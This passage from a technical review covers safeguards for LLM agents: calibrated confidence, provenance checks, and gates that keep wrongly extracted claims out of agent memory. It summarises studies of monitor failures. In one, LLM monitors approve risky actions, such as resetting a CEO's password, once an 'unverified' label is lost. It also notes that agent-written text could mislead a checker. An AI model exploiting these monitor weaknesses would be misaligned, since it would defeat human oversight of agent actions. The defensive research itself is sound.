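These methods need calibrated probabilities, meaning that claims assigned a probability of 0.90 are right about 90% of the time. Suppose the extractor assigns 0.99 to version 2.4.2 but is right in only 90% of such cases. The gate calculates an expected loss of 1 (0.01 × 100), which is less than the loss of 5 from holding, so it allows the deployment. If the true version is vulnerable whenever the extractor is wrong, the real expected loss is still 10. Over 1,000 such deployments, the total loss is about 10,000 if the gate allows them all, compared with 5,000 if it holds them all.

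Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Another common measure, AUROC, covers only ranking. It is the chance that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. An extractor that gives 0.99 to every right claim and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks perfectly, but a gate that holds claims below 0.95 would accept them all. Good ranking is enough for choosing which claims a person should review first, but a threshold based on the consequences of accepting or holding a claim also requires calibration.

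### Getting a confidence from a language model

A designer can estimate the extractor's uncertainty from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, from the confidence it states when asked, or from how often its answers agree over several runs. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable. A model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse.

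**Token probabilities.** A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show how much these probabilities depend on the preceding text. Using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, they kept each answer fixed and read its token probabilities in different contexts, including after the question alone and after the prompt that had produced the answer. The table gives averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set.

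| Confidence signal | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability after the question alone | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The original prompt improved the ranking but not the average calibration. The token probabilities were mostly too low after the question alone, with a mean of 0.149, but they were too high after the original prompt, with a mean of 0.732. A designer should record token probabilities while the extractor writes the claim and still check them against real accuracy. Some model providers don't make these probabilities available.

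**Stated confidence.** Studies disagree about how useful a model's stated confidence is. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning can worsen their calibration. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained with reinforcement learning usually did worse with stated confidence than with token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) goes further, describing the stated confidence of seven frontier models as uninformative.

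On long research tasks, however, *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that stated confidence ranked finished answers well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Stated confidence beat every token-based measure in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The models had 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so size may explain part of the difference from Kim and Kang's results. The tasks also differed, and neither study tested claim extraction.

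Asking a model to rate its confidence in an existing claim may work less well. When Kim and Kang supplied the answers themselves, the models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones, and it changed with how the right answer was written. Asking the model "How sure are you that the version is 2.4.2?" in a second call may therefore add little.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, tested a fact-checker based on GPT-5.4 that could return "uncertain". It abstained on 6 of 95 claims and was right on 97.8% of the rest. A simpler system with the same model and web search had to answer every time and was right on 97.9%. Each system gave two wrong verdicts, so the six abstentions brought no visible benefit. With the costs from the deployment example, the simpler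 system would lose 200 and the one that could abstain would lose 230. The two systems used different tools, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention.

The simpler system's stated confidence had a calibration error of only about 0.01, but nearly all its answers were right, so it would have looked just as well calibrated if it had always stated 98%. An extractor that is right 98% of the time could have a similarly low calibration error even if its confidence never fell on difficult claims.

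Agreement across repeated runs can be measured without access to token probabilities, but the extra runs take more compute. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared agreement with two other signals on 50 difficult science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence, and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its own answer was true. The sample was too small to establish which signal is best.

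### Errors that every run shares

Agreement between runs shows how stable a model's answer is, not how likely it is to be right. Suppose a confusing layout in 2% of texts always makes the extractor take the advisory's version instead of the installed one, and each run on the other texts has an independent 1% chance of error. A single run is then wrong about 3% of the time. A majority vote over five runs removes almost all of the random errors, but all five runs still agree on the wrong version in the texts with the confusing layout. Adding more runs therefore can't bring the error rate below 2%.

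Ding measured how common such errors are on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options. In a university course, 53 participants ran the models 50 times per question, using their own prompts. The table shows how often at least 80% of the runs gave the same answer, and how often that answer was wrong.

| Model | At least 80% agreement | Wrong despite agreement |
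|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers agreed across runs most often but were no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini's. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of questions and was wrong on 36% of those. These rates don't carry over to extractors, because extracting a version number is much easier than answering these questions, and a few of the questions may have faulty answer keys. But an extractor can also repeat a mistake across runs.

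Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1-mini kept the same majority answer across orders for only 35% of 48 questions. This suggests that repeating an extraction works better if each run changes something that shouldn't matter. For example, the extractor could read the lock file before the advisory in one run and after it in the next. If the claimed version changes with the order, the gate has detected an error that identical runs could have missed.

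Using a second company's model may help less than it seems. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 shared questions that both got wrong. Chance would have produced about five matches. A parser that reads the lock file directly provides better evidence than another model, because it doesn't interpret the text.

Repeated runs are more useful against omissions. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, used them in a system that checks an agent's explanations of software bugs. In each bug, a program used a value before setting it. The agent explained 20 bugs five times each, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. An LLM then translated each explanation into formal facts, such as "this value is unset at line 375" or "this value flows from line 375 to line 2538". A logic program checked whether these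 facts showed that an unset value reached the point where the buggy program used it.

With one extraction run, the checker could confirm only 18 of the 88 valid explanations, largely because the LLM had left out facts that the explanations contained. Sistla and colleagues then ran the extraction five times and combined the results, keeping every fact that appeared in at least one run. This raised the number of confirmed explanations to 36.

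Pooling restores missing facts, but it also collects false ones. Sistla and colleagues argue that the formal check will catch inconsistencies, but it tests whether the facts support the conclusion, and they left comparing the facts with the actual code to future work. A false fact that is consistent with the others could therefore complete a proof. In the deployment case, if one run wrote 2.4.1 and four wrote 2.4.2, pooling would help as long as a rule allowed only one installed version and the gate held the deployment when it found two. If all five runs wrote 2.4.2, the gate would find no conflict. Because runs can agree on a false claim, agreement is also an unreliable test for storing a claim in an agent's memory.

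### Correcting the confidence

A designer can correct an extractor's overconfident scores without changing the extractor. If an audit covers 500 claims with a stated confidence of 0.99 and finds 450 of them right, the gate should use 0.90 in place of 0.99. This restores the expected loss of 10 in the example, so the gate holds the deployment. Bunescu used a smoother version of this correction, isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from the program's scores to the observed accuracy.

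Training can also improve calibration, though not always enough. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a training method called CalibSFT. In one test, the researchers took a majority vote over several runs and averaged the stated confidence of the runs that agreed with it. In that test, training reduced the calibration error from 17.62 to 9.67 percentage points on familiar kinds of data and from 30.53 to 18.19 on unfamiliar ones. An average error of 18 points is far too large for a gate whose threshold is 5%.

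Conformal prediction offers a guarantee even if the extractor's probabilities are badly calibrated. Instead of correcting each probability, it produces a set of candidates that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For version numbers, it works like this:

1. Collect n texts for which the right version is known, for example 99.
2. Give each text a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the extractor gave to the right version.
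3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, for example 5%. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 95th score, called q.
4. For a new text, keep every version whose score is no higher than q.

The set will contain the right version at least 95% of the time. If q is 0.95, the gate keeps every version with a probability of at least 0.05. In the running example, it keeps 2.4.2 and 2.4.1, and holds the deployment because 2.4.1 is vulnerable. When an overconfident extractor is wrong, it gives the right version very little probability, which raises q. The gate then keeps more versions and holds more deployments.

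The guarantee assumes that the new text and the 99 collected texts are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. A new model, a new advisory format or a text written by an attacker can break this assumption. The guarantee is also an average over all deployments. If 10% of deployments are vulnerable, all the misses could fall among them, so the set could lack the right version for half of them. Setting q from vulnerable deployments alone applies the 5% limit to them.

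The same idea works for lists of free-text claims. The system scores each claim and removes those below a cut-off, chosen so that at least 95% of texts should have no unsupported claims left. This method suits a written answer better than a gate, because a removed claim may be the exception that forbids the action. The guarantee covers only the claims that remain.

### Uncertainty over many steps

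An agent may take dozens of steps between reading a text and acting on it, and uncertainty in one step affects the next. *UProp* (2025) divides the uncertainty of each decision into a part from the current step and a part inherited from earlier ones. It estimates the inherited part from sampled runs of the agent, since the number of possible runs grows exponentially with their length. The proof that this estimate converges to the true value assumes local smoothness, which roughly means that similar histories lead to similar decisions. This assumption may fail at a gate, where changing 2.4.1 to 2.4.2 reverses the decision.

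Low confidence early in a run is also a poor reason to stop it. Li and colleagues had agents state their confidence at every step of research tasks that allowed up to 80 tool calls. Halfway through, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60 for predicting whether the final answer would be right. Even 90% of the way through, all were below 0.70. Combining five signals in a trained classifier didn't help.

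Li and colleagues think the main reason is that agents often change direction. On one benchmark, 86.8% of runs contained at least one detected change, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one example, an agent looked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 95% after it combined the clues and found him. The early confidence figures were for searches that the agent later abandoned.

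One recommendation is to use confidence at the end of a run to decide whether to start again. That works for a research answer, because nobody has used it yet, but an agent can deploy something in the middle of a run. The gate must therefore check the probability that the claim behind the action is correct, and the system has to store that probability with the claim when it extracts it. If a later step rewrites the claim as plain text, the probability can be lost, along with any label that marks the claim as unverified.

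## What provenance checks catch and what they miss

A provenance check can test three things, and a wrong claim can pass two of them. The table applies all three tests to the claim from the deployment case, "installed version: 2.4.2", which points to a lock file that pins 2.4.1.

| Question | What the check does | Result for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Opens the file at the recorded location | Pass, because the lock file is there |
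| Is the source trusted? | Looks up the file's location, author or signature in a list of accepted sources | Pass, because this is the program's own lock file |
| Does the source support the claim? | Compares the claim with the text | Fail, because the file pins 2.4.1 |

Ordinary code can easily check whether a cited source exists and whether it is trusted. An existence check rejects a citation that a model made up, and a trust check rejects a version number from an anonymous web page. But neither compares the claim with the source's text, so neither can detect an extraction error.

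Whether a source can be trusted also depends on what the claim is about. The lock file is the right source for the installed version, and the advisory for which versions are vulnerable. If the pointer for "installed version: 2.4.2" led to the advisory, a check that only looked for a trusted publisher would still pass the claim. A stricter check would accept only a lock file as the source of an installed version.

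### Tracing an action to its evidence

ProvenanceGuard, the system that She and colleagues compared with a plain LLM judge, checks the provenance of a whole action. Before a tool call runs, it goes through three stages and blocks the call at the first failure:

1. An LLM checks whether the tool suits the agent's current subtask. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel and the agent calls a tool that sends money, the check fails.
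2. An LLM looks for evidence for each parameter in the user's request and in the results of earlier tool calls. An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. The evidence doesn't have to contain the exact value, so two months of rent at $850 a month supports $1,700. Parameters that the agent has to compose, such as the body of an email, are exempt.
3. An LLM looks for other reasonable ways to carry out the request, without seeing the proposed action. If a user writes only "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so ProvenanceGuard blocks the call. Hiding the proposed action makes it harder for the LLM to simply justify it.

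The explicit definitions account for much of the improvement over the plain judge. On the benchmark Agent-SafetyBench, adding them to a single prompt cut the error rate from 44.3% to 14.7%, and the three stages cut it to 2.1%. On WorkBench, the three-stage version still had an error rate of 18.7%. The WorkBench figure is probably the better guide to how ProvenanceGuard handles a wrong version number, because its cases include wrong tools and wrong parameter values, while those in Agent-SafetyBench mostly involve incomplete requests.

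ProvenanceGuard also interrupted only 13.0% of the 326 WorkBench runs in which the agent had worked correctly, compared with 31.2% for the plain judge. On Agent-SafetyBench, She and colleagues found no significant increase in unnecessary interruptions, but they had only 34 correct runs to test.

A wrong extracted value could still pass, because ProvenanceGuard accepts as evidence anything an earlier tool call returned. If the extractor runs as a tool and wrongly returns "installed version: 2.4.2", a later call that relies on 2.4.2 has evidence in the history. The check can establish that the agent didn't invent the number, but not that the extractor copied it correctly. Although She et al. did not test this case, it follows from their definitions.

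### Recording what each claim rests on

Other systems follow the chain further back, from a statement to the claims it rests on and then to the claims beneath those. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built one for long conversations, in which a model may rely on a claim that somebody has since withdrawn. It works in three steps:

1. An LLM called the Interpreter turns each utterance into one or more of eight operations and identifies the claims involved.
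2. A symbolic engine, which is ordinary code that applies fixed rules, uses these operations to update a dependency map. The map links each claim to the claims that support it and records its standing, which can be active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.
3. When the model proposes a statement, the engine starts at the record for that statement and follows the links to everything beneath it. The statement is grounded if every claim along the way is active or resolved. Otherwise, or if the statement has no record, the engine flags it.

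The table shows the eight operations with invented utterances about the library.

| Operation | Example | Effect on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | "The lock file pins 2.4.2." | Adds an active claim with no links beneath it |
| Hypothesize | "Then the program should be safe to deploy." | Adds an active claim with links to its support |
| Support | "The security scan found nothing." | Adds a link to further support |
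| Undermine | "That scan doesn't cover this library." | Weakens a claim |
| Revise | "I misread the file. It isn't 2.4.2." | Abandons a claim |
| Resolve | "Agreed, it's safe to deploy." | Marks a claim as resolved |
| Expand awareness | "There may be a second copy of the library." | Adds a possibility that nobody had considered |
| Question | "Which version does the test server use?" | Adds an open question but no claim |

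In symbols, let Dep\*(c) be the set that contains the record for statement c and every record the engine can reach from it. Let S be the set of all records that are active or resolved. The statement is grounded when:

Dep\*(c) ⊆ S

He and colleagues prove that the engine accepts exactly the statements that meet this condition. They also prove that, when somebody withdraws a claim, the engine can list exactly the claims with a recorded path to that claim. Neither step needs an LLM, and listing the affected claims took less than a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

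These guarantees apply to the map, so they are only useful if the Interpreter has built it correctly. Suppose it wrongly records the lock file's version as 2.4.2. An observation has no links beneath it, so the engine stops there and never opens the file. The statement "the program is safe to deploy" then counts as grounded. The proof also assumes the system has matched the proposed statement to the right record.

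The map can even contain a contradiction. The engine guarantees that no claim in good standing has a recorded objection against it, but this only covers objections the Interpreter has recorded. Under the system's rules, a new value for the same attribute counts as another observation unless the speaker explicitly contradicts the old one. So if one engineer reports 2.4.2 and another later reports 2.4.1, both claims could stay active.

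He and colleagues measured the effect of the Interpreter's errors with a form of oracle substitution. One version of the system received the correct updates in structured form, while in the other, GPT-4o extracted every update from raw text. On ReviseQA, a benchmark that edits a set of facts seven times and tests a conclusion after each edit, the two versions differed by at most 2.26 percentage points at the easy and hard levels. On a benchmark that replaces 35% to 40% of its facts during the test, they differed by at most 1.5 points. The Interpreter also recorded a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 ReviseQA edits that withdrew a claim that the conclusion depended on.

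The map helped most when claims had changed. On a set of long, open-ended conversations, the version that worked from raw text scored 0.249 on questions that involved a revised claim, compared with 0.202 for a system that only retrieved relevant passages. On questions where no claim had been revised, the two were almost equal, with 0.347 for the map and 0.353 for the retrieval system.

The Interpreter did less well on a conversation that He and colleagues wrote, in which three engineers debug a failure. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the utterances best, with an F1 score of 0.91 overall and 0.83 on the key turns, where a claim's standing changed or a new possibility came up. It got the complete set of operations right on 63% of all turns and 30% of the key turns. GPT-4o had F1 scores of 0.81 overall and 0.74 on the key turns.

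The test covered only 13 turns, including four key ones, so these figures are rough. Newer models may do better. But errors at the key turns can do the most harm. If the Interpreter misses a withdrawal, the old claim stays active and the engine keeps accepting statements that depend on it.

When the map is correct, the engine's main advantages over an LLM seem to be speed and consistency. In 64 test cases with known dependencies, the engine found every step that a withdrawn claim affected. GPT-4o did the same when given only the relevant chain of reasoning, and it was right in 61 cases when given the full text of about 51,000 tokens.

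### When the word "unverified" disappears

A correct check doesn't help if its result never reaches the component that makes the decision. In many agent systems, one model proposes an action, a second summarises the discussion, and a memory component shortens the summary. A monitor, usually another LLM, then approves or refuses the action. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) studies cases in which these steps preserve a claim but drop its "unverified" label. Hu calls this verification-status laundering, and ordinary summarising can cause it without an attacker.

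Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to an analytics dashboard. Each monitor judged every action under four conditions:

- **No claim:** the request made no mention of authorisation.
- **Marker visible:** "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized".
- **Marker lost:** "this action is authorized".
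- **Explicitly verified:** "VERIFIED: this action is authorized".

The table gives the approval rates for the 11 monitors. For the first nine, which are open models, the rate is the average probability that the monitor assigned to approving the action. For the last two, which Hu accessed through their providers, it is the share of sampled answers that approved the action.

| Monitor | No claim | Marker visible | Marker lost | Explicitly verified |
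|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3% | 78.1% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0% | 83.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 86.3% |
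| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2% | 88.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

When the marker disappeared, approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Approval also rose sharply for Qwen2.5-7B and the last two monitors. For all 11 monitors, approval rates for claims with no status and verified claims differed by at most 6 percentage points.

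The other six monitors each approved about 65% or more of the risky actions even with the marker. The most extreme, Qwen2.5-3B, approved 4% of the actions when nobody claimed authorisation and 99% when the claim came with an explicit warning that it was unverified.

The open models in this test have at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger monitors may respond better. Removing the marker also removed the words that attributed the claim to Planner-Agent, so Hu tested different labels separately. Qwen2.5-14B approved 16% of the actions when the label was "UNVERIFIED" and 87% when it was only "requester-reported". Recording who made a claim therefore doesn't replace recording whether anyone has checked it.

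Unsupported claims of authorisation also raised approval rates on two existing safety benchmarks. Averaged over nine open models, approval rose from 15.6% to 29.8% for harmful prompts and from 53.0% to 73.5% for unsafe tool calls. The "UNVERIFIED" marker lowered these rates to 22.5% and 62.9%.

Hu then measured how often ordinary components lose the status. Five models each compressed 50 notes for storage in memory, and two stronger models judged the results. The status was missing from 36% of Mistral-7B's compressed notes and 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Summarisers lost it in only 10% to 13% of 60 outputs, nearly all of them from the smallest model. One output was "Reset the CEO's password and send the new password, as per authorization."

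### The cost of the marker

In another experiment, a summariser and a memory compressor rewrote each marked claim before the monitor made its decision. Hu included 16 safe actions, such as adding a new employee to a team calendar, to count how many the monitor wrongly blocked.

| Monitor | Risky actions approved, marker intact | Risky actions approved, after rewriting | Safe actions refused, marker intact | Safe actions refused, after rewriting |
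|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

With the marker intact, the monitors stopped nearly all the risky actions but also refused roughly half or more of the safe ones. After rewriting, they refused no safe actions and approved most of the risky ones. The marker made the monitors more cautious in general without helping them tell risky actions from safe ones.

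The value of that caution depends on how common risky actions are. Averaged over the three monitors, keeping the marker lowered the false-pass rate from 68% to 3% and raised the false-block rate from 0% to 68%. If 100 of 1,000 actions are risky, keeping the marker prevents 65 false passes but causes 612 false blocks. It is then worthwhile only if a false pass is more than about nine times as bad as a false block.

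### Why keeping the words is not enough

When Hu replaced the small summariser with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of outputs that kept the wording of the status rose from 59% to 98%. But two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions, compared with 0% to 4% when given the original marker. The summaries often presented the authorisation as the main point and moved the warning to the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available."

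Hu also added an "UNVERIFIED" tag to the end of 15 notes that had lost their status. Approval fell by 15 to 27 points but stayed between 41% and 69%. Instructing the monitors to accept only verified authorisation removed the effect of losing the marker in two Qwen models but increased it in a smaller one. The instruction also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse many more safe actions, even ones with verified authorisation.

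Hu recommends storing the status as structured data attached to the claim, but does not build such a system. A structured format does not reliably protect the status if a language model has to copy it. When the status was in a JSON field (a labelled slot in a common data format), Qwen2.5-7B kept it in 85% to 88% of summaries and Llama-3.1-8B kept it in 10%. When it was in ordinary prose, Qwen kept it in only 20% to 25% of summaries and Llama kept it in all of them. Ordinary code should therefore carry the status, so that no model can drop it while rewriting the claim.

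### Typed records

Structured records also need rules about what their labels mean. He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, propose such rules for what an agent may state about itself, its user and the people they deal with. Each record has a type, an origin, links to the records it depends on, a period of validity and limits on who may see it. The types form three groups:

- grounded history, such as an event that the system observed or a report from an authenticated person
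- derived material, such as a calculation or an interpretation of earlier records
- unverified material, such as a search result, a hypothesis or a model's background knowledge

A record that depends on unverified material can never become grounded history. If the system derives a new record from it, the system keeps the original and links the new record to it. An agent therefore can't turn a guess into an observed fact by storing it and retrieving it later.

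Provenance checks mainly test whether a source exists and is trusted. They can also detect false agreement, where several records seem to confirm one another but come from the same source. Two records count as independent only if their original sources don't overlap, so five extraction runs on one lock file count as a single source even if they all agree.

Before the agent makes a statement, a final check looks for a stored claim that matches it exactly and has enough current support. In 24 test cases, this check blocked or qualified all 19 unsafe statements and allowed all five supported ones. A simpler rule based on source labels let through 18 of the 19.

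He and Yu wrote these cases to test their own rules, and the claims were already in structured form, so no model had to extract anything. Their proof assumes that extraction is complete and correct. The final check compares the agent's statement with the stored claim, not with the original text. If the store wrongly lists the installed version as 2.4.2, the statement "the installed version is 2.4.2" is still an exact match.

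The types could still help with an extraction error. A designer could record 2.4.2 as a model's interpretation of the lock file, not as an observation. The safeguard could then require a comparison with the file before using any version number of that type.

### Passing provenance between agents

The framework that Cao and Dou tested can keep earlier answers to the three questions attached to a claim, but it does not produce those answers. It helped most when five different models handled each claim in turn. After the fifth model, 95.7% of outputs were still equivalent to the original claim, compared with 31.3% when the models passed on only text.

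The provenance was less stable than the claim. When the same model handled all five stages, 84% to 94% of outputs at each stage contained the complete record. In the mixed chain, four of the models returned the record at least 99.67% of the time, but Mistral did so only 64.6% of the time. The model after Mistral scored 99.93%, but this doesn't show that any lost information was recovered, because the score measures only whether a model returned the record it had received.

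Here too, the models had to copy the record themselves. If code had attached it to each output, a model could not have damaged it. But code can't check whether a record still fits a claim that a model has reworded, so the safeguard also needs to compare the new wording with the source.

### Comparing the claim with its source

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a system that makes this comparison. Their system, SAURON, grades an agent's finished work against a list of criteria:

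1. A model called the investigator searches the log of the agent's activity and the files it produced. It submits each claim with a locator, which identifies the exact place where the evidence should be.
2. The system retrieves the content at that place. If it can't, it rejects the claim.
3. If the claim is about an exact value, ordinary code compares the two. A claim that a lookup returned $200 fails if the log shows $250.
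4. If the claim needs interpretation, a separate model call, the faithfulness checker, receives only the claim and the cited passage. It doesn't see the investigator's reasoning, which might bias it.
5. A final step accepts the investigator's verdict on a criterion only if the verified claims support it. A criterion that is still undecided when the budget runs out counts as not met.

On 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks, SAURON had an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, the strongest competing system. Sanayei and colleagues also prepared 637 pairs of runs, with one faulty and one clean run in each. SAURON detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Even with the full activity log, Gandalf detected 74% and raised false alarms on 7%.

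The planted faults were mistakes by the agent, such as reporting a change that had never taken effect, so the 97% doesn't show how often SAURON would catch a wrong extracted claim. A more informative test removed parts of the system. Without the faithfulness checker, the F1 score on 860 criteria fell by 0.03 and the cost by about a third. The small drop in F1 suggests that most of the investigator's claims were already good enough, so a less reliable extractor might benefit more from the check.

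Sending exact values to the faithfulness checker instead of using code to compare them made almost no difference, partly because such values were rare in the test. A safeguard for software versions deals mostly with exact values, and using code to compare them is still the better choice there because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time.

The faithfulness checker is itself a model, and Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that it can reject supported claims and accept unsupported ones. Text that an agent wrote to influence the checker could also mislead it.

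Even the exact comparison can fail if the locator is wrong. If the investigator cites the advisory as the source of the installed version, code will find 2.4.2 there and accept the claim, unless the safeguard accepts only the lock file for such claims. A check can also fail because the cited passage is too short. A checker that receives "Version 2.4.1 is safe" without the heading "Windows" can't detect that the claim has lost its context.

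SAURON works after a run has ended, but a safeguard has to compare the claim with its source before the agent acts. The safeguard should store the result separately from the results of checking whether the source exists and is trusted. If a claim has passed only those two checks, its record would be "source exists: yes; source trusted: yes; text supports claim: not checked". If a model later rewrites a claim that has passed all three, code should reset the last field to "not checked", because the comparison applied only to the earlier wording.

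## Keeping wrongly extracted claims out of an agent's memory

A wrong claim can spoil many decisions instead of one if the agent stores it. Many agents have a long-term memory of short claims, which an extractor writes after each session and the agent searches when a new task begins. In later tasks, the agent usually gets the claim without the text it was extracted from, so it sees nothing that contradicts the error.

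Suppose the extractor reads the lock file of Billing, the invented program from earlier, which pins the library Larch at 2.4.1. It stores "Billing uses Larch 2.4.2". Three later tasks then go wrong:

1. **The agent retrieves the claim.** A user asks for a deployment of Billing. The agent finds the version in memory and doesn't open the lock file, so the gate lets the vulnerable program through.
2. **The agent cites the claim as evidence.** A manager asks which programs the security advisory affects. The agent writes a report that lists Billing as safe, and the extractor later reads that report and stores "Billing is not affected". Memory now holds two records that seem to confirm each other, although both come from one misreading.
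3. **The agent derives a new claim.** An engineer asks whether the payments server still needs its temporary block on remote logins. The agent reasons that every program on the server is safe and stores "The payments server no longer needs the block".

If somebody now corrects the version number in the original record, the other two records stay unchanged. The last one mentions neither Billing nor Larch, so a search for the wrong version wouldn't find it. *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark that scores the extraction, updating and use of memories separately, also reports that errors accumulate and grow from one stage to the next.

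### Checking a claim before storing it

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, propose a gate that compares each claim with its source before the claim enters memory. An LLM receives the claim m and the source context c, and rates how strongly the context supports the claim, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). The gate repeats this K times and averages the ratings s:

p(m | c) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

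The gate rates a claim against its source several times and stores the claim if the average rating reaches a threshold. Zhang and Li recommend five ratings and a threshold of 0.7. If the ratings for "Billing uses Larch 2.4.2" against the lock file were 0.1, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, the average would be 0.08 and the gate would reject the claim. Most of the benefit comes from comparing the claim with the source. Repeating the rating adds little, since all five ratings can share a mistake. Going from one rating to ten improved the precision of the stored facts by two points at most.

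Many memory systems already filter what they store by relevance, novelty or recency, but these filters can't detect extraction errors. Zhang and Li give the example of a memory that Alice graduated in 2015 when the year in the source is 2012. Both versions are about Alice's education, both are new to the store, and both have the same timestamp. Likewise, 2.4.2 is as relevant to a deployment as 2.4.1.

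To test the gate, Zhang and Li built a benchmark from 200 short texts that a model wrote on five subjects, such as a recipe and a spacecraft's mission log. Each text came with five correct candidate facts and five deliberately wrong ones, which had a changed number, a changed name, a negation or an added contradiction. The system then answered questions from its memory.

Without a gate, the model Qwen2.5-32B had an F1 score of 0.474 on these questions. With the gate, wrong facts fell from 50% to 1.2% of the memory and the score rose to 0.840. Rejecting facts at random gave 0.443, so the gain didn't come from a smaller memory. A faster version of the gate, which makes one call and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no", kept out every wrong fact and scored 0.824. The standard gate therefore seems to have restored nearly all of the score lost to wrong facts.

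The gate did much worse on real conversations with planted errors. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Test | Wrong facts stored | Right facts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic texts | about 12 of 1,000 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 15 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Conversations about personal details (MSC) | 22 of 41 | 3 of 41 |

Facts in the long conversations were often implicit or spread over many turns, but the gate requires explicit support. These two tests also used wrong facts stated by a speaker, not extraction errors. The gate checked whether those facts contradicted what the memory already held, not whether a statement had been copied correctly. The synthetic result is probably the better guide for a lock file or a tool's output, but Zhang and Li call it an upper bound because the texts were unambiguous and the same model wrote them and did the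 checking.

A real extractor gets far fewer than half of its claims wrong, which makes the gate less useful. Suppose it writes 1,000 claims and 20 are wrong. At the rates from the long conversations, the gate would keep out 14 wrong claims and about 412 right ones. Losing the right claims is acceptable if the agent can reopen the source whenever its memory has no answer, but it is a heavy loss if the source was a conversation that nobody kept.

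### What happens after a false claim gets in

When agents share a memory, one agent's error can become evidence for the others. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents that shared a memory for six rounds. Each agent read a separate set of invented sources, some of them false, and proposed claims. A policy decided whether to admit each claim to the shared memory, and a separate model then answered a question using only that memory. The researchers tested eight policies and components of two published memory systems, with agents based on four models, including Claude Opus 5.

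When the memory store held only a false claim about a subject, the answering model repeated it in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. When the store also held a true claim, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, though many others gave both values. A safeguard that keeps two conflicting readings of a lock file is therefore safer than one that keeps only the first. This benefit appeared only in scenarios where an authoritative source later confirmed the truth.

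The teams' policies admitted 1,695 false beliefs to the store, and none was ever corrected. The software allowed a policy to contest, demote or replace a belief in every round, but none of the tested policies did, so the result doesn't measure how well correction would work. It does show that common admission policies have no way to recover from their own mistakes. In nearly all runs with a false belief, the first one entered the store in round one or two.

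The policies also differed in which falsehoods they admitted:

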